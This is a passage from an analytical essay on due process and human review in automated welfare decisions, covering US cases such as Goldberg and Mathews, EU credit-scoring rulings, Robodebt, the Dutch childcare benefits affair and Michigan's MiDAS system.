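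When the recipients sued, New York did not have to warn them before cutting their payments. The city then introduced a procedure that required a caseworker to discuss any doubts with the recipient and a supervisor to agree that the payments should end. The recipient then received a letter giving the reasons and had seven days to ask a more senior official to review the file. She could send that official a written statement but could not appear in person. She could have a full hearing only after the payments had stopped, and if she won, she would receive the money that had been withheld.

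Up to three officials therefore considered the case before the cut, but the Court still held the procedure unconstitutional. Its main reason was that people on welfare have nothing else to live on. Stopping payments during a dispute may deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live while he waits", and someone looking for food has little time to argue with an authority. The Court accepted that New York would probably never recover the money it paid to ineligible people in the meantime, but thought continuous payment to eligible people mattered more.

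A written statement was not enough, because many recipients could not write effectively and had no professional help. Nor could they adapt their argument to the points that the official seemed to find important. The caseworker could not safely speak for them either, having usually gathered the evidence against them. The hearing could be short and informal, but the Court required:

- notice of the reasons, in time to answer them
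- a chance to give evidence orally and question opposing witnesses
- permission to bring a lawyer, though not at public expense
- an impartial decision-maker who had not taken part in the original decision
- a decision based only on the law and the evidence at the hearing, with reasons

An authority could also simply go on paying until the full hearing.

*Goldberg* comes close to the access test. It puts a human before the cut, but only for recipients who want a hearing, so it would not have helped the woman in hospital. The Court also left open whether people need an oral hearing when nobody disputes the facts, so the pensioner whose supplement falls by €3 because of a published rate could not rely on the ruling. The case does not settle whether a machine could conduct the hearing, since nobody was proposing that in 1970.

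Justice Hugo Black dissented. He thought officials had probably put many people on the rolls by mistake in their haste to relieve suffering, and he objected that the state would now have to keep paying even those who had committed fraud. He also expected that protecting existing recipients would make new applicants wait longer, because officials would spend more time investigating them before paying them anything.

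### From a fixed rule to a balance

Six years later, the Court refused to extend *Goldberg* to disability benefits. George Eldridge had received these benefits since 1968. In March 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, and he answered that his condition had not improved. The agency obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, then told him in writing that it thought he had recovered, explained why and invited further evidence. He replied that he had arthritis of the spine, not a strained back, and that the agency already had enough evidence of his disability. His benefits ended after July, and he could have a hearing only after that. The government conceded that people waited 10 to 11 months for a decision after requesting a hearing. Because they first had to ask the agency to reconsider, the Court concluded that more than a year passed between the cut and the final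 decision.

Justice Powell (1976), in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, wrote for the majority that what due process requires generally depends on three factors:

1. the private interest that the decision affects
2. the risk of a wrongful loss under the existing procedure, and the probable value of more or different safeguards
3. the government's interest, including the cost and administrative work of those safeguards

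Disability benefits do not depend on financial need, so Powell thought recipients would usually have more to fall back on than people on welfare. The risk of error seemed lower because the decision rested mainly on written medical reports. Recipients could also see from the questionnaire which information mattered, and their representatives could see the whole file. As for cost, most people would ask for a hearing if it kept their payments going, and the money might come from funds meant for other deserving claimants.

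Figures that Powell himself cites make the first of these arguments look weak. In 1965 the families of disabled workers had an average of $4,862 in cash, stocks and bonds, but the median was $940, so a minority with savings raised the average. Justice William Brennan noted in dissent that the Eldridges had lost their home and their furniture after the benefits stopped. Powell held that procedures should suit "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions", and a claimant who fails to answer because she is in hospital may well be one of those exceptions.

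*Mathews* does not, however, allow an authority to cut benefits without any human involvement. A doctor and a trained assessor had judged Eldridge's case, and a federal examiner had reviewed their conclusion. The Court held that he was not also entitled to a hearing. Replacing these people with a program changes the risk of error, so an authority cannot assume that weighing the factors would give the same result. *Adaptable Due Process*, an American law review article, argues that courts may need to weigh them again, because automated cut-offs are difficult to challenge and less money is available for legal aid.

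### The balance in numbers

Suppose an authority plans 10,000 cuts, of which 20% are wrong. An official can check each one for €30 and will catch three quarters of the errors. A wrong cut does €400 of harm.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong cuts | 10,000 × 20% | 2,000 |
| Errors caught | 2,000 × 75% | 1,500 |
| Harm prevented | 1,500 × €400 | €600,000 |
| Cost of checking | 10,000 × €30 | €300,000 |

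The check prevents twice as much harm as it costs. It would break even if 10% of the cuts were wrong.

Nobody knows the error rate in advance. In *Mathews*, the parties put forward reversal rates ranging from 3.3% to 58.6%. The highest rate covered only people who had lost at the first review and appealed again. The rate for all adverse decisions was 12.2%. The government got 3.3% by leaving out mistakes that the agency had corrected at the first review, which usually took about two months. In the invented example, the check would prevent €366,000 of harm at an error rate of 12.2%, enough to justify its cost, but only €99,000 at 3.3%. None of the three figures is a true error rate, because they leave out mistakes that nobody challenged and include reversals based on new medical evidence.

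An average error rate may also not show where checks are most useful. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 cuts are suspensions for not answering a letter, and 60% of these are wrong, compared with 10% of the other 8,000. The total is still 2,000 wrong cuts. Checking only the suspensions would cost €60,000 and prevent €360,000 of harm, while checking the rest would cost €240,000 and prevent €240,000 of harm. An authority with few officials should therefore assign them to check the suspensions.

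Speed also matters because the authority has to keep paying until the official finishes. If each person receives €30 a day, and the authority never recovers what it pays to the 8,000 people it was right to cut, each day of delay costs €240,000. Checking all 10,000 cases would still be worthwhile if it took one day, at a total cost of €540,000, but not if it took two. This counts every payment to an ineligible person as a complete loss, which is too strict if the person is poor and spends the money on food. Even so, the *Goldberg* majority had good reason to tell New York that prompt hearings would keep the cost down.

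### Mashaw's objection

In *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication* (1976), Mashaw criticized the Court for working out how to weigh procedures without settling what they are for. A calculation like the one above may be adequate if the only purpose of procedures is to avoid mistakes. But Mashaw thought the Court should also have considered the view that people's dignity entitles them to take part in decisions about their own lives, whether or not this changes the result.

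The authority spends €240,000 on checking the 8,000 cuts that turn out to be correct, and the table shows no benefit from it. But if an official has spoken to these people, each of them has learned what the authority believes and had a chance to answer. The calculation doesn't count this. Its result would be the same if a second program caught the same 1,500 errors without speaking to anyone.

One could value being heard at, say, €10 a person and add that to the benefits, but whoever chose the figure would then largely decide the outcome. Mashaw wanted courts to discuss such choices openly. But dignity cannot have unlimited weight, or an authority would have to interview every pensioner about a change of €3. The objection is strongest when the claimant knows something that is not in her file, such as why she missed an appointment. It is an argument for listening to her, and an official who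 reads her file and signs the decision without contacting her does no more for her dignity than the second program.

### Figures that nobody could check

The Idaho case *K.W. v. Armstrong* shows that human involvement can achieve little when nobody can examine the calculation. The money in dispute paid for care at home rather than living costs, but the judge applied the same constitutional guarantee of due process. *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations*, a report by Brown, Richardson and colleagues for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit, describes how the case began. In 2011 and 2012, Richard Eppink, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho, received call after call from people who had no idea why the state had cut their support. The lawsuit became a class action for more than 4,000 people with intellectual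 and developmental disabilities.

Under the system Idaho adopted in 2011, an assessor met each person and scored how much help they needed with tasks such as eating and dressing. The assessor typed the scores into a "budget tool", which calculated an amount. Managers could raise the amount only if the person's "health and safety" required more, and the state had not defined that phrase.

In 2016 the judge found that failures in how Idaho built and ran the tool made the system unconstitutional. The state had based it on a small and unrepresentative set of data, and assessors had to do so much copying that human error was very likely. Idaho knew it needed to recalibrate the tool every year to keep up with the cost of care, but failed to. It did not let people see the whole assessment form or all of their results, and it had no way to audit whether the budgets met their needs.

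The assessor who met the claimant did not set the budget, and the manager who could change it had no clear standard for doing so. Adding another official would not have helped much unless that person knew how the tool had reached its figure. Claimants needed to know this too, because someone who knows only that her budget has fallen cannot tell which score or price is wrong.

The EU's Court of Justice has dealt with similar problems in two cases about credit scores. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), a lender had refused a loan after receiving an unfavourable score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method in general terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

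The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise people could be left without an explanation, since the lender would not know how the agency had produced the score and the agency would not have to explain a decision it had not formally made. An authority therefore cannot avoid the EU rules on automated decisions just by having an official sign what the computer proposes.

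It is less clear when an official's involvement is enough. If a model gives a claim a high fraud score and an official then investigates it properly, the score has only selected the case. If officials suspend almost everyone with a high score, the score probably determines the outcome. An authority could record how often officials depart from the model, but they might rarely do so either because they defer to it or because it is usually right. To find out which, someone would have to test officials on cases where the model is known to be wrong.

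*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned the explanation people are owed for an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to learn the procedure and principles actually used in her case, in a form she could understand. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step would not meet that requirement, but it might be enough to tell her how the outcome would have changed if her personal data had been different. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

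This comes close to making the reason test a legal requirement, and a computer could write the explanation. But the ruling concerns a right to information on request, so an authority could stop someone's money and provide a perfect explanation several weeks later. Both cases involved private companies. The same data protection law covers benefits authorities, although national legislation can restrict the right of access for certain public purposes.

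### A correct calculation with an irrational result

Courts have also found problems other than errors. Danielle Johnson and three other single mothers earned monthly wages and received Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people on low incomes. A computer calculates the benefit for each monthly assessment period from the wages received in that period. The women were normally paid around the end of their assessment periods. When payday fell on a weekend or a bank holiday, their employers paid them early, so they received two months' wages in one period and none in the next.

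They lost money overall, because parents may earn a certain amount each month before the benefit starts to fall. Suppose a mother earns £1,000 a month, can keep the first £300 without a deduction, and loses 63p of benefit for each further pound, the rate at the time. Her benefit normally falls by £441 a month, or £882 over two months. If both wages count in the same month, the deduction is 63% of £1,700, or £1,071. The other month has no deduction, but it also has no wages to set against its £300 allowance, so she is £189 worse off over the two months. She also has to budget for one month with very little benefit.

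In *R (Johnson) v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2020), the Court of Appeal accepted that the computer had followed the regulations. The High Court had interpreted them in a way that avoided the problem, but the appeal judges thought this stretched the wording too far. They found for the women instead because the minister had acted irrationally by refusing to make an exception. English judges very rarely reach that conclusion about a complicated benefit scheme. The department had argued that an exception would be expensive and undermine the automated system. The judges said the problem was predictable, affected many people arbitrarily, and worked against the scheme's own aim of encouraging people to work. The government changed the regulations later that year so that one of the wages could count in a different period.

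Most of the six tests would have missed this. The regulations left no discretion, the wage record showed the fact the regulations depended on, and a letter explaining the deduction would have been accurate. If Johnson had reached an official before each payment, the official could only have confirmed the figures. She needed someone who had power over the regulations and had noticed that the same complaint kept coming back. A human check on individual cases helps with a fault like this only if officials report what they see and someone acts on it.

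### South Africa's relief grant

Faults in a program can also save an authority money, which gives it less reason to look for them. South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant, introduced in May 2020, now pays R370 a month to working-age adults with almost no income. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains in *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (Wits University, 2026) that regulations made in April 2022 required people to apply online and in many cases made the computer's result final. The program checked bank accounts and government databases for signs of income. The number of people receiving the grant fell from around 16 million at first to 5.6 million by 2022.

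According to Gaffley, the program counted a bank deposit as evidence of income even if it was a loan or belonged to somebody else, and the databases were out of date and full of errors. The income limit is R624 a month, so someone who borrowed R700 from her sister could lose the grant. The record test is meant to catch this weakness, since the program checked for deposits when the rule was about income.

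In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria held that the online-only application process for the SRD grant, the bank checks and the flawed database checks were unlawful. The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and #PayTheGrants, a campaign group, brought the case. Judge Leonard Twala found that the online process had an "ulterior purpose". Daily Maverick's *SRD grant system design has ‘ulterior purpose’ to exclude people* (2026) quotes his finding that officials had stayed within their budget by using procedural barriers to reduce the number of qualifying people who received the grant.

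Sowetan's *Why government is challenging ruling on ‘exclusionary’ SRD grant* (2026) reports that the government had money for about 8 million people, although it accepted that up to 18.3 million might qualify. Paying all of them R370 a month would cost about R81 billion a year, compared with the R33.6 billion it had set aside for 2024/25. The government says it was checking carefully to avoid paying people by mistake, which is a legitimate aim but does not explain the size of the budget. Officials handling the claims by hand with the same budget would also have had to turn away millions of eligible people, but they would at least have known they were doing so.

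Unsuccessful applicants could appeal only online. allAfrica's *SRD Grant Battle Reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (2026) gives two figures from the applicants' side of the dispute: 33% of the database checks wrongly excluded people, and 99% of appeals failed. If anything like a third of the original decisions were wrong, the appeals missed almost all the mistakes, though a 99% failure rate could also mean that the original decisions were nearly always right. An appeal process that misses almost all mistakes does not provide useful human review, whoever is formally responsible for it.

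The High Court ordered the government to accept applications in person, raise the income limit and increase the grant over time. Applying in person would let people explain a deposit to someone, but the order doesn't require an official to decide every claim. Gaffley stresses that automated decisions are not unlawful in themselves.

None of this has taken effect, because the government appealed. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and reserved judgment. *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that the court had still not ruled by 25 November. The government has extended the grant until March 2028, but it cannot go ahead with the permanent policy meant to replace it until the court decides. The High Court's findings are good evidence of how the system worked, but its legal conclusions may be overturned on appeal.

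### Who gets to court

A lawsuit can reveal facts an authority has not published. In Idaho, no claimant could have learned from her own notice that the state had skipped the annual recalibration or had no audits. A court can also order an authority to change a system for everyone, including people who never complained.

A court cannot tell how often a system goes wrong, because the people who sue are not a representative sample. They may not stay in the case for long either. Most of the plaintiffs in *Goldberg* received a hearing or had their payments restored during the case. DeJesus got his money back the day after he filed his complaint, although nobody had settled whether he used drugs. An authority that restores payments to anyone who sues can avoid a ruling against it and go on treating everyone else as before. Class actions make this harder, since paying the named claimants does not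 satisfy the rest of the class.

Suing also takes time and resources that people without an income rarely have. A footnote in *Goldberg* quotes two scholars on appeals, which they say require "a degree of security, awareness, tenacity, and ability which few dependent people have". Brown and colleagues found that successful lawsuits almost always bring relief late, and sometimes only temporarily. The Idaho judgment came about five years after the state introduced its tool, and the South African case began in July 2023. The Contrarian's *The Algorithm Said No*, an opinion article against automated refusals, recounts the case of Omega Young, a cancer patient in Indiana. An automated system ended her benefits because she had missed an appointment while in hospital, and she won her appeal the day after she died.

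Organisations can sue on behalf of people who could not do so alone, as they did in Idaho and South Africa. Because their money is limited, they usually prefer cases where one fault affects thousands of people in the same way. The woman in the invented case had already received her €840, and her remaining loss was a debt to her landlord. If a clerk had caused this by misfiling her bank statements, winning her case would have helped nobody else, and probably nobody would have paid for a lawyer.

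## What public inquiries found when automated cuts went wrong

A public inquiry can uncover facts that no claimant could afford to bring to court. Australia's Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme received more than 958,000 documents from the government and heard 115 witnesses, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Governments set up inquiries after disasters, so inquiries cannot show how often automation works well. They are much better evidence of how a particular failure happened and whether a person could have stopped it.

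### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services compared tax records with claimants' declarations long before Robodebt. According to the Royal Commission's overview of the scheme, reprinted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* by the legal blog barnoldlaw (2023), compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files with large discrepancies each year. An officer read the file, asked the claimant about the difference and, if that did not settle it, required the employer to provide more detailed pay records. The department could claim a debt only after this review.

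Robodebt began with pilots in 2015 and went fully online in September 2016. It worked like this:

1. The tax office gave the department each employer's figure for a person's pay over the year, or over whatever part of it the employer had entered.
2. A program compared this figure with the income the person had declared.
3. If they differed, the department wrote to the person and asked her to confirm or correct the employer's figure online.
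4. If she did not reply, agreed with the figure or could not explain the difference, the program spread the pay evenly over the fortnights in the period.
5. Wherever the averaged pay was more than she could earn without losing benefit, the program calculated an overpayment. The department could add a 10% penalty.
6. The department deducted the debt from her current benefit. If she no longer received one, it demanded repayment, and it could use debt collectors or take her tax refund.

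The system's rules stayed the same until a person changed them. Elea Wurth, a partner at the consultancy Deloitte who studied the system for the Commission, called it "relatively basic" automation that could not learn from its mistakes (The New Daily, 2023).

### The averaging error

Suppose someone earns A$1,300 a fortnight for 10 fortnights and nothing for the other 16. She claims benefit only in those 16. The rates here are simplified.

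| Period | Actual pay per fortnight | Averaged pay per fortnight |
|---|---|---|
| 10 fortnights in work | A$1,300 | A$500 |
| 16 fortnights on benefit | A$0 | A$500 |
| Total for the year | A$13,000 | A$13,000 |

The benefit rules disregard the first A$100 of fortnightly pay and deduct half of the rest from the benefit. If she had earned the A$500 a fortnight that the program assumes, her benefit should have been A$200 lower. Over 16 fortnights, the program therefore calculates an overpayment of A$3,200, and the penalty raises the debt to A$3,520. She actually owes nothing, because she had no pay in any fortnight for which she claimed.

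Both columns add up to the same yearly income, so comparing the total with the tax record would not reveal the mistake. By law, the benefit depended on income in each fortnight because it was meant to support people when they had little or none.

Averaging also gets the amount wrong when someone has concealed her pay. Suppose the same woman also claimed a benefit of A$600 a fortnight in four of the fortnights when she was working, without declaring her wages. The correct deduction is A$600 each time, so she owes A$2,400. The program deducts A$200 in all 20 fortnights and bills her A$4,000. That total leaves out two thirds of the real overpayment and includes A$3,200 she does not owe.

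Austaxpolicy cites 2014 national statistics showing that about 53% of casual workers had pay that varied between pay periods. It also quotes a student who had worked full-time for the first half of a year, then stopped and claimed a study allowance. The department averaged the student's wages over the whole year.

In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser on such questions, said averaging could support a debt only if the department had further evidence. That evidence would have to show that the person had earned a steady fortnightly income over exactly the period the employer had declared, and a department that had it would hardly need to average.

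### How the burden of proof moved to the claimant

The department should have had to prove that a person owed the money, because it was making the claim. Under Robodebt, it presented a figure and the person had to disprove it. In Parliament of Australia's *Data matching*, a Senate committee described the checking of income as having "largely been outsourced" to claimants. Carney identifies this reversal of the burden of proof as one of the scheme's legal faults, along with income averaging and the failure to apply the proper standard of proof.

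People often could not meet this burden. The department asked about wages from up to five years earlier, although its website had told claimants to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed, and some claimants did not want a former boss to know that they had been on benefits. The department left the compliance division's telephone number off its letters so that people would respond online, which saved staff time.

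Many people never saw the letters, because the department sent them to the postal addresses or online accounts it had on record for people who had stopped claiming years before. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. By 27 January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those in the online phase. An appendix to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* contains a separate debt notice for cases with "no customer contact", so the department had expected that some people would not respond and had planned to raise debts against them when they didn't.

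Replying could be just as risky. Some people logged on and confirmed their annual wages, which were correct. Nobody warned them that the program would average the figure and use it against them. The debt notices did not explain the calculation, so people could not tell which fortnights the department thought they had misreported. By contrast, *The Automated Welfare State* (2023) reports that case officers in Sweden's student support programme explained differences in yearly income and let people correct wrong information immediately.

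In the 2015 version, the department's staff handled cases manually, but they still relied on tax data to raise a debt if a person did not respond. A human was therefore involved before the cut and could still apply the same false assumption. Under the older procedure, compliance officers had been able to protect people because they obtained evidence from employers, which the new procedure no longer required.

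### Why Robodebt lasted more than four years

In late 2014, lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefit policy, advised that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging and wrongly stated that the department would not change how it assessed income.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission later investigated whether the people involved had acted corruptly. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official had intentionally misled colleagues while they prepared the proposal, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The Commission referred neither official for prosecution because there was not enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct.

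The Commonwealth Ombudsman reported in April 2017 that the system followed the law, and ministers cited the report to answer critics. The Ombudsman's *AIAL OCI Speech and Paper* explains that the office regarded the debts as accurate decisions "based on the information which is available to DHS", the human services department. By that definition, a debt could be accurate even if the person owed nothing, as long as the department didn't have the information to show it.

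Claimants could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, where some members ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department corrected those claimants' debts but otherwise ignored the rulings, which was easier because the tribunal did not publish decisions at this level. *The Automated Welfare State* reports that external review corrected only 0.05% of robodebts, or about 400 if the total was 794,000.

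In August 2018 an outside law firm gave the Department of Social Services draft advice that averaging was unlawful, but the department never obtained a final version or acted on the draft. Madeleine Masterton, a claimant, then went to the Federal Court. The Department of Human Services recalculated her debt as nil, hoping to end the case without a ruling. It conceded only in a second case, brought by Deanna Amato. In November 2019 the government announced it would stop relying on averaging alone.

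The delay greatly increased the number of people involved. The Commission thought the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by the beginning of 2017, and that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised it then. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) records 220,439 reviews before 2017 and 928,751 in the two later phases, so about four fifths of the reviews came after that point.

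### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Having an official involved is not enough to prevent unjust decisions. In the Netherlands, officials checked parents' claims, demanded documents, stopped payments and considered objections, yet the parliamentary inquiry called its report *Ongekend onrecht* (Unprecedented Injustice, December 2020). The government resigned the following month.

Childcare benefit covers part of the cost of a nursery or childminder, and parents pay the rest. The tax authority pays the benefit in advance, using the parents' estimates of their income and hours of care, and calculates the final amount after the year ends. If a parent could not prove she had paid her full share, the authority could reclaim everything she had received that year.

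Three things contributed to the harm.

#### The risk model

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a statistical model to score childcare benefit applications for the risk that they were wrong, and staff examined those with the highest scores. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in July 2020 that it was unlawful and discriminatory for the model to use whether an applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) adds that the officials who examined a high-scoring application were not told why the model had selected it. They could look for missing documents, but they could not judge whether the suspicion was reasonable.

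The model made some people more likely to face a check, but it did not decide how much they owed. A team of investigators also selected people for checks by targeting childcare agencies that they suspected of helping parents cheat. The National Ombudsman's *Geen powerplay maar fair play* (No Power Play but Fair Play, 2017) examined the treatment of 232 families who used one childminding agency. The authority stopped their benefit before establishing whether each family was entitled to it. People made these decisions, and a better risk model would not have prevented them.

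#### The all-or-nothing rule

The debts were so large mainly because of how the authority read the law. Suppose a mother's childcare costs €12,000 a year, of which the benefit covers €11,000 and she must pay €1,000. She can prove that she paid €800 of her share, but not the other €200. On a proportionate reading, she is entitled to a benefit in proportion to the €11,800 of costs she has proved, which is about €10,817, so she must return €183. On the authority's all-or-nothing reading, she must return the full €11,000, which is 60 times as much.

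An official who checked a parent's receipts carefully could still demand the whole benefit back if she had not shown all her costs. The Council of State, the highest Dutch court for benefit disputes, accepted this reading of the law for years. In October 2019 it changed its position and ruled that the authority could award the benefit in proportion to the costs a parent had shown. Until then, even a careful judge might side with the authority when a parent appealed.

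#### Presumed fraud

The authority also treated ordinary mistakes as signs of dishonesty. The Ombudsman found that it had asked the 232 families for evidence without telling them clearly what was missing, then took much longer than the law allowed to decide many of their objections. If officials thought a parent had acted intentionally or with gross negligence, they refused her a repayment plan based on what she could afford. A mother with a debt of €11,000 might then have to repay it much faster than her income allowed. When other parents finally obtained their files, they found that the authority had blacked out large parts of them.

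This suspicion had a political background. Zajko describes growing pressure in the Netherlands to tackle welfare fraud after several incidents involving people with an immigration background. A second parliamentary inquiry, *Blind voor mens en recht* (Blind to People and the Law, 2024), held government, parliament and the courts responsible for a harsh fraud policy that neglected people's legal protection.

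Of the three causes, the disproportionate rule seems to have done the most financial damage. Under a proportionate rule, the mother in the example would have owed €183 even if the model had selected her unfairly. The risk model affected who was harmed. Without it, the authority would have checked a different group of people, probably a less discriminatory selection, but each could still have faced a ruinous bill. The presumption of fraud made the harm harder to escape. Without it, the mother would have had more time to find the missing receipts and a repayment plan she could afford.

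In March 2017 the authority's own lawyer, Sandra Palmen, advised it to compensate parents in the case of the childminding agency, but her superiors did not follow the advice. The Council of State changed its reading of the law two years after the Ombudsman's report, and compensation took much longer. In December 2024 Palmen became the minister responsible for repairing the damage. By 2025 the authorities had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

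### Michigan's fraud system

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which it used to accuse people of fraud automatically. Michigan has held no inquiry comparable to the Australian and Dutch ones, so the evidence comes mainly from the agency's own review and from court cases. A federal appeals court described how the system worked in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), but at that stage of the case it had to assume that the claimants' allegations were true.

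MiDAS compared claimants' reports with records from employers. The claimants alleged that it sometimes spread their wages over a quarter, much as Robodebt spread wages over a year. Someone who had earned $5,200 in four weeks would appear to have earned $400 in each of the quarter's 13 weeks. If she had claimed benefits for the other nine weeks, she would appear to have lied.

The agency then sent a questionnaire asking whether she had intentionally given false information and why she had believed she was entitled to benefits. She had to choose from prepared answers and reply within 10 days. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people no longer used. If she did not reply, or if the program treated her answers as an admission, it found her guilty of fraud. The notice accused her of intentionally misleading the agency or concealing information, but did not explain what she had done.

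Fraud requires intent, and an unanswered questionnaire is weak evidence of what someone intended when she filled in a form years earlier. Michigan law then allowed a fraud penalty of four times the overpayment, so an overpayment of $1,000 could become a debt of $5,000 before interest. People had 30 days to appeal, and the agency could later take money from their wages and tax refunds. People who first learned of the accusation from a reduced paycheck had usually missed the appeal deadline.

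The agency stopped fully automated fraud findings in 2015 and later reviewed its past cases:

| How the agency reached the finding | Cases | Fraud finding wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| MiDAS with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

That makes about 44,000 false accusations of fraud. The review looked only at fraud, so some of these people may still have owed money from an ordinary overpayment.

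Cases with human involvement had an error rate of 44%, about half the rate of cases without it. This is some of the best evidence from the three affairs that officials can help, but the agency did not assign cases to people at random, so those cases may have been easier or harder from the start. An error rate of 44% is also far too high for accusations of fraud. Human involvement was often not enough to establish what the claimant had intended.

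### The three failures compared

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefit | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer's part | Matching, averaging and raising debts | Scoring some claims for checks | Matching and fraud findings |
| Officials' part | Enquiries, recovery and reviews | Checks, reclaims and objections | Some findings and appeals |
| Reason given | A debt, without the calculation | Missing proof, often unspecified | Intentional deception, without the facts |
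| Ways to contest | Online reply, then review and tribunal | Objection, then courts that backed the rule | Questionnaire, then appeal within 30 days |
| Scale | 526,000 people | More than 40,000 recognised parents | About 44,000 wrong fraud findings |
| Initial repayment | A$746 million in refunds | €30,000 or more for each recognised victim | About $21 million in refunds |
| Time until the practice ended | More than four years | Many years, until 2019 | About two years |

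All three authorities treated missing evidence as evidence against the person. The Australian department assumed that people who sent no payslips had earned their average income every fortnight. Dutch officials reclaimed a parent's entire childcare benefit if the parent could not prove a payment, and Michigan's MiDAS system classified a failure to reply as intentional fraud. Only the Dutch authority used the kind of statistical model people usually fear, and that model did not determine how much people owed.

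This gives some support to the view that automation was not the main problem. Carney cites an article by the social policy scholar Paul Henman whose subtitle calls Robodebt "not a techno-failure". Henman emphasises the culture of the public service. But without automation, officials with the same attitudes could not have produced so many false debts, and the department would have had more time to notice complaints. The old Australian procedure handled about 20,000 files a year, while Robodebt at full speed sent 20,000 notifications a week.

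### Whether a human before the cut would have helped

A compliance officer using the old procedure would have prevented most false robodebts, provided she had fortnightly pay records, the power to demand them from employers, and permission to close the case if nobody could provide them. The staff who worked on the manual version in 2015 had only the tax figure and an instruction to go ahead if the person didn't reply, and they raised false debts too.

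Such checks would have taken far too long at the planned scale. The first proposal covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, and officers reviewing 20,000 a year would have needed 43 years to finish. The department could have hired more people, but the expected savings depended on not doing so. The Commission thought that the files officers had already examined probably contained most of the money worth recovering, so reviewing fewer cases might have cost the public little.

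Dutch parents needed a different remedy, because an official was already involved in their cases. That official would have had to know why the model had selected the claim, tell the parent which document was missing, and wait for it before stopping the money. This would have helped parents who had complete records, but not those with a small gap in them, because the law as the Council of State interpreted it left a debt of €11,000 where €183 would have been fair. To help those parents, someone above the official had to change the rule or have the courage to argue for a different reading in court.

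To do better than the program in Michigan, an official would have had to speak to the claimant and probably the employer, then decide whether a discrepancy was a lie, a misunderstanding or a mistake in the wage record. She would also have needed to be able to say that she did not know. If she had had to choose between "fraud" and "no fraud" from an unanswered questionnaire, she might have done little better.

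In all three programs, a simple rule change could have prevented much of the harm without involving an official in every case. The Australian program could have closed cases where it had no fortnightly records. The Dutch authority could have calculated benefits in proportion to proven costs, and Michigan could have prohibited fraud findings based on a failure to respond. These rules would have let some people keep money they owed. To recover it, an authority would have had to send an official to find the evidence, which is a sensible use of an official's time.

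People inside the authorities had proposed such changes or at least warned of legal problems. The Australian lawyers of 2014 and Palmen in 2017 had the expertise to judge the policies and reached sound conclusions, but could not stop them. As in the British case about early paydays, only someone with the power to change the rules could correct the fault for everyone.

### Compensation in 2025 and 2026

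A refund does not compensate someone for years of debt. The first settlement of Australia's Robodebt class action, which the Federal Court approved in June 2021, provided A$112 million including legal costs. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* describes the payments as interest. The claimants' lawyers appealed in September 2024, after the Royal Commission uncovered evidence about what officials knew.

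The government agreed to a further settlement in September 2025. Under the terms the court approved on 23 June 2026, the settlement provides A$475 million in compensation, A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million to run the scheme (Services Australia, *New robodebt class action settlement*). About 125,000 registered claimants will share the compensation, according to Garbutt-Young in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*. That averages A$3,800 each. Claimants can choose a fixed payment, which the lawyers expect to make between October 2026 and March 2027, or an individual assessment. Payments for individual assessments start in mid-2028, so someone who received a false debt in 2016 could wait twelve years.

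People also had to register to receive any compensation. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) set a deadline of 6 March 2026, although the court later allowed registrations until 15 May. Services Australia sent the notices by post, email, text message or to online accounts. Former claimants had missed the original debt letters because the department was using old addresses and accounts, and some may have missed the notices for the same reason. How many did is unknown, because not everyone with a robodebt was eligible.

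In October 2022, nine years after MiDAS began, Michigan agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action. A few months earlier, its Supreme Court had confirmed that people could sue the state for damages over violations of their constitutional rights.

The Dutch government has tried to speed up compensation by paying every recognised victim at least €30,000, whatever the original debt. Parents can claim more if their losses were greater, but this requires a much longer assessment, and many were still waiting in 2025. The flat payment gives some families more than they lost, but falls far short for others who lost a home or business. It spares families from having to prove every euro of their losses to the state, which had once reclaimed a year's benefit because of a missing receipt.

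## What auditors and ombudsmen found in working systems

Auditors and ombudsmen can examine a system while it is still paying and cutting benefits, whereas Robodebt's royal commission began nearly three years after the government had stopped using income averaging. They can also demand emails, test plans and case counts that no claimant could obtain. But they too often begin work only after complaints, so their findings don't reliably show how often systems go wrong. The findings are much more useful for tracing a fault to the meeting or line of code where it began. In Australia, for example, the software was never updated to reflect a new legal duty to use discretion, and staff were never told about it. In Britain, officials removed a check that had worked in a trial.

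### Australia's penalties for jobseekers

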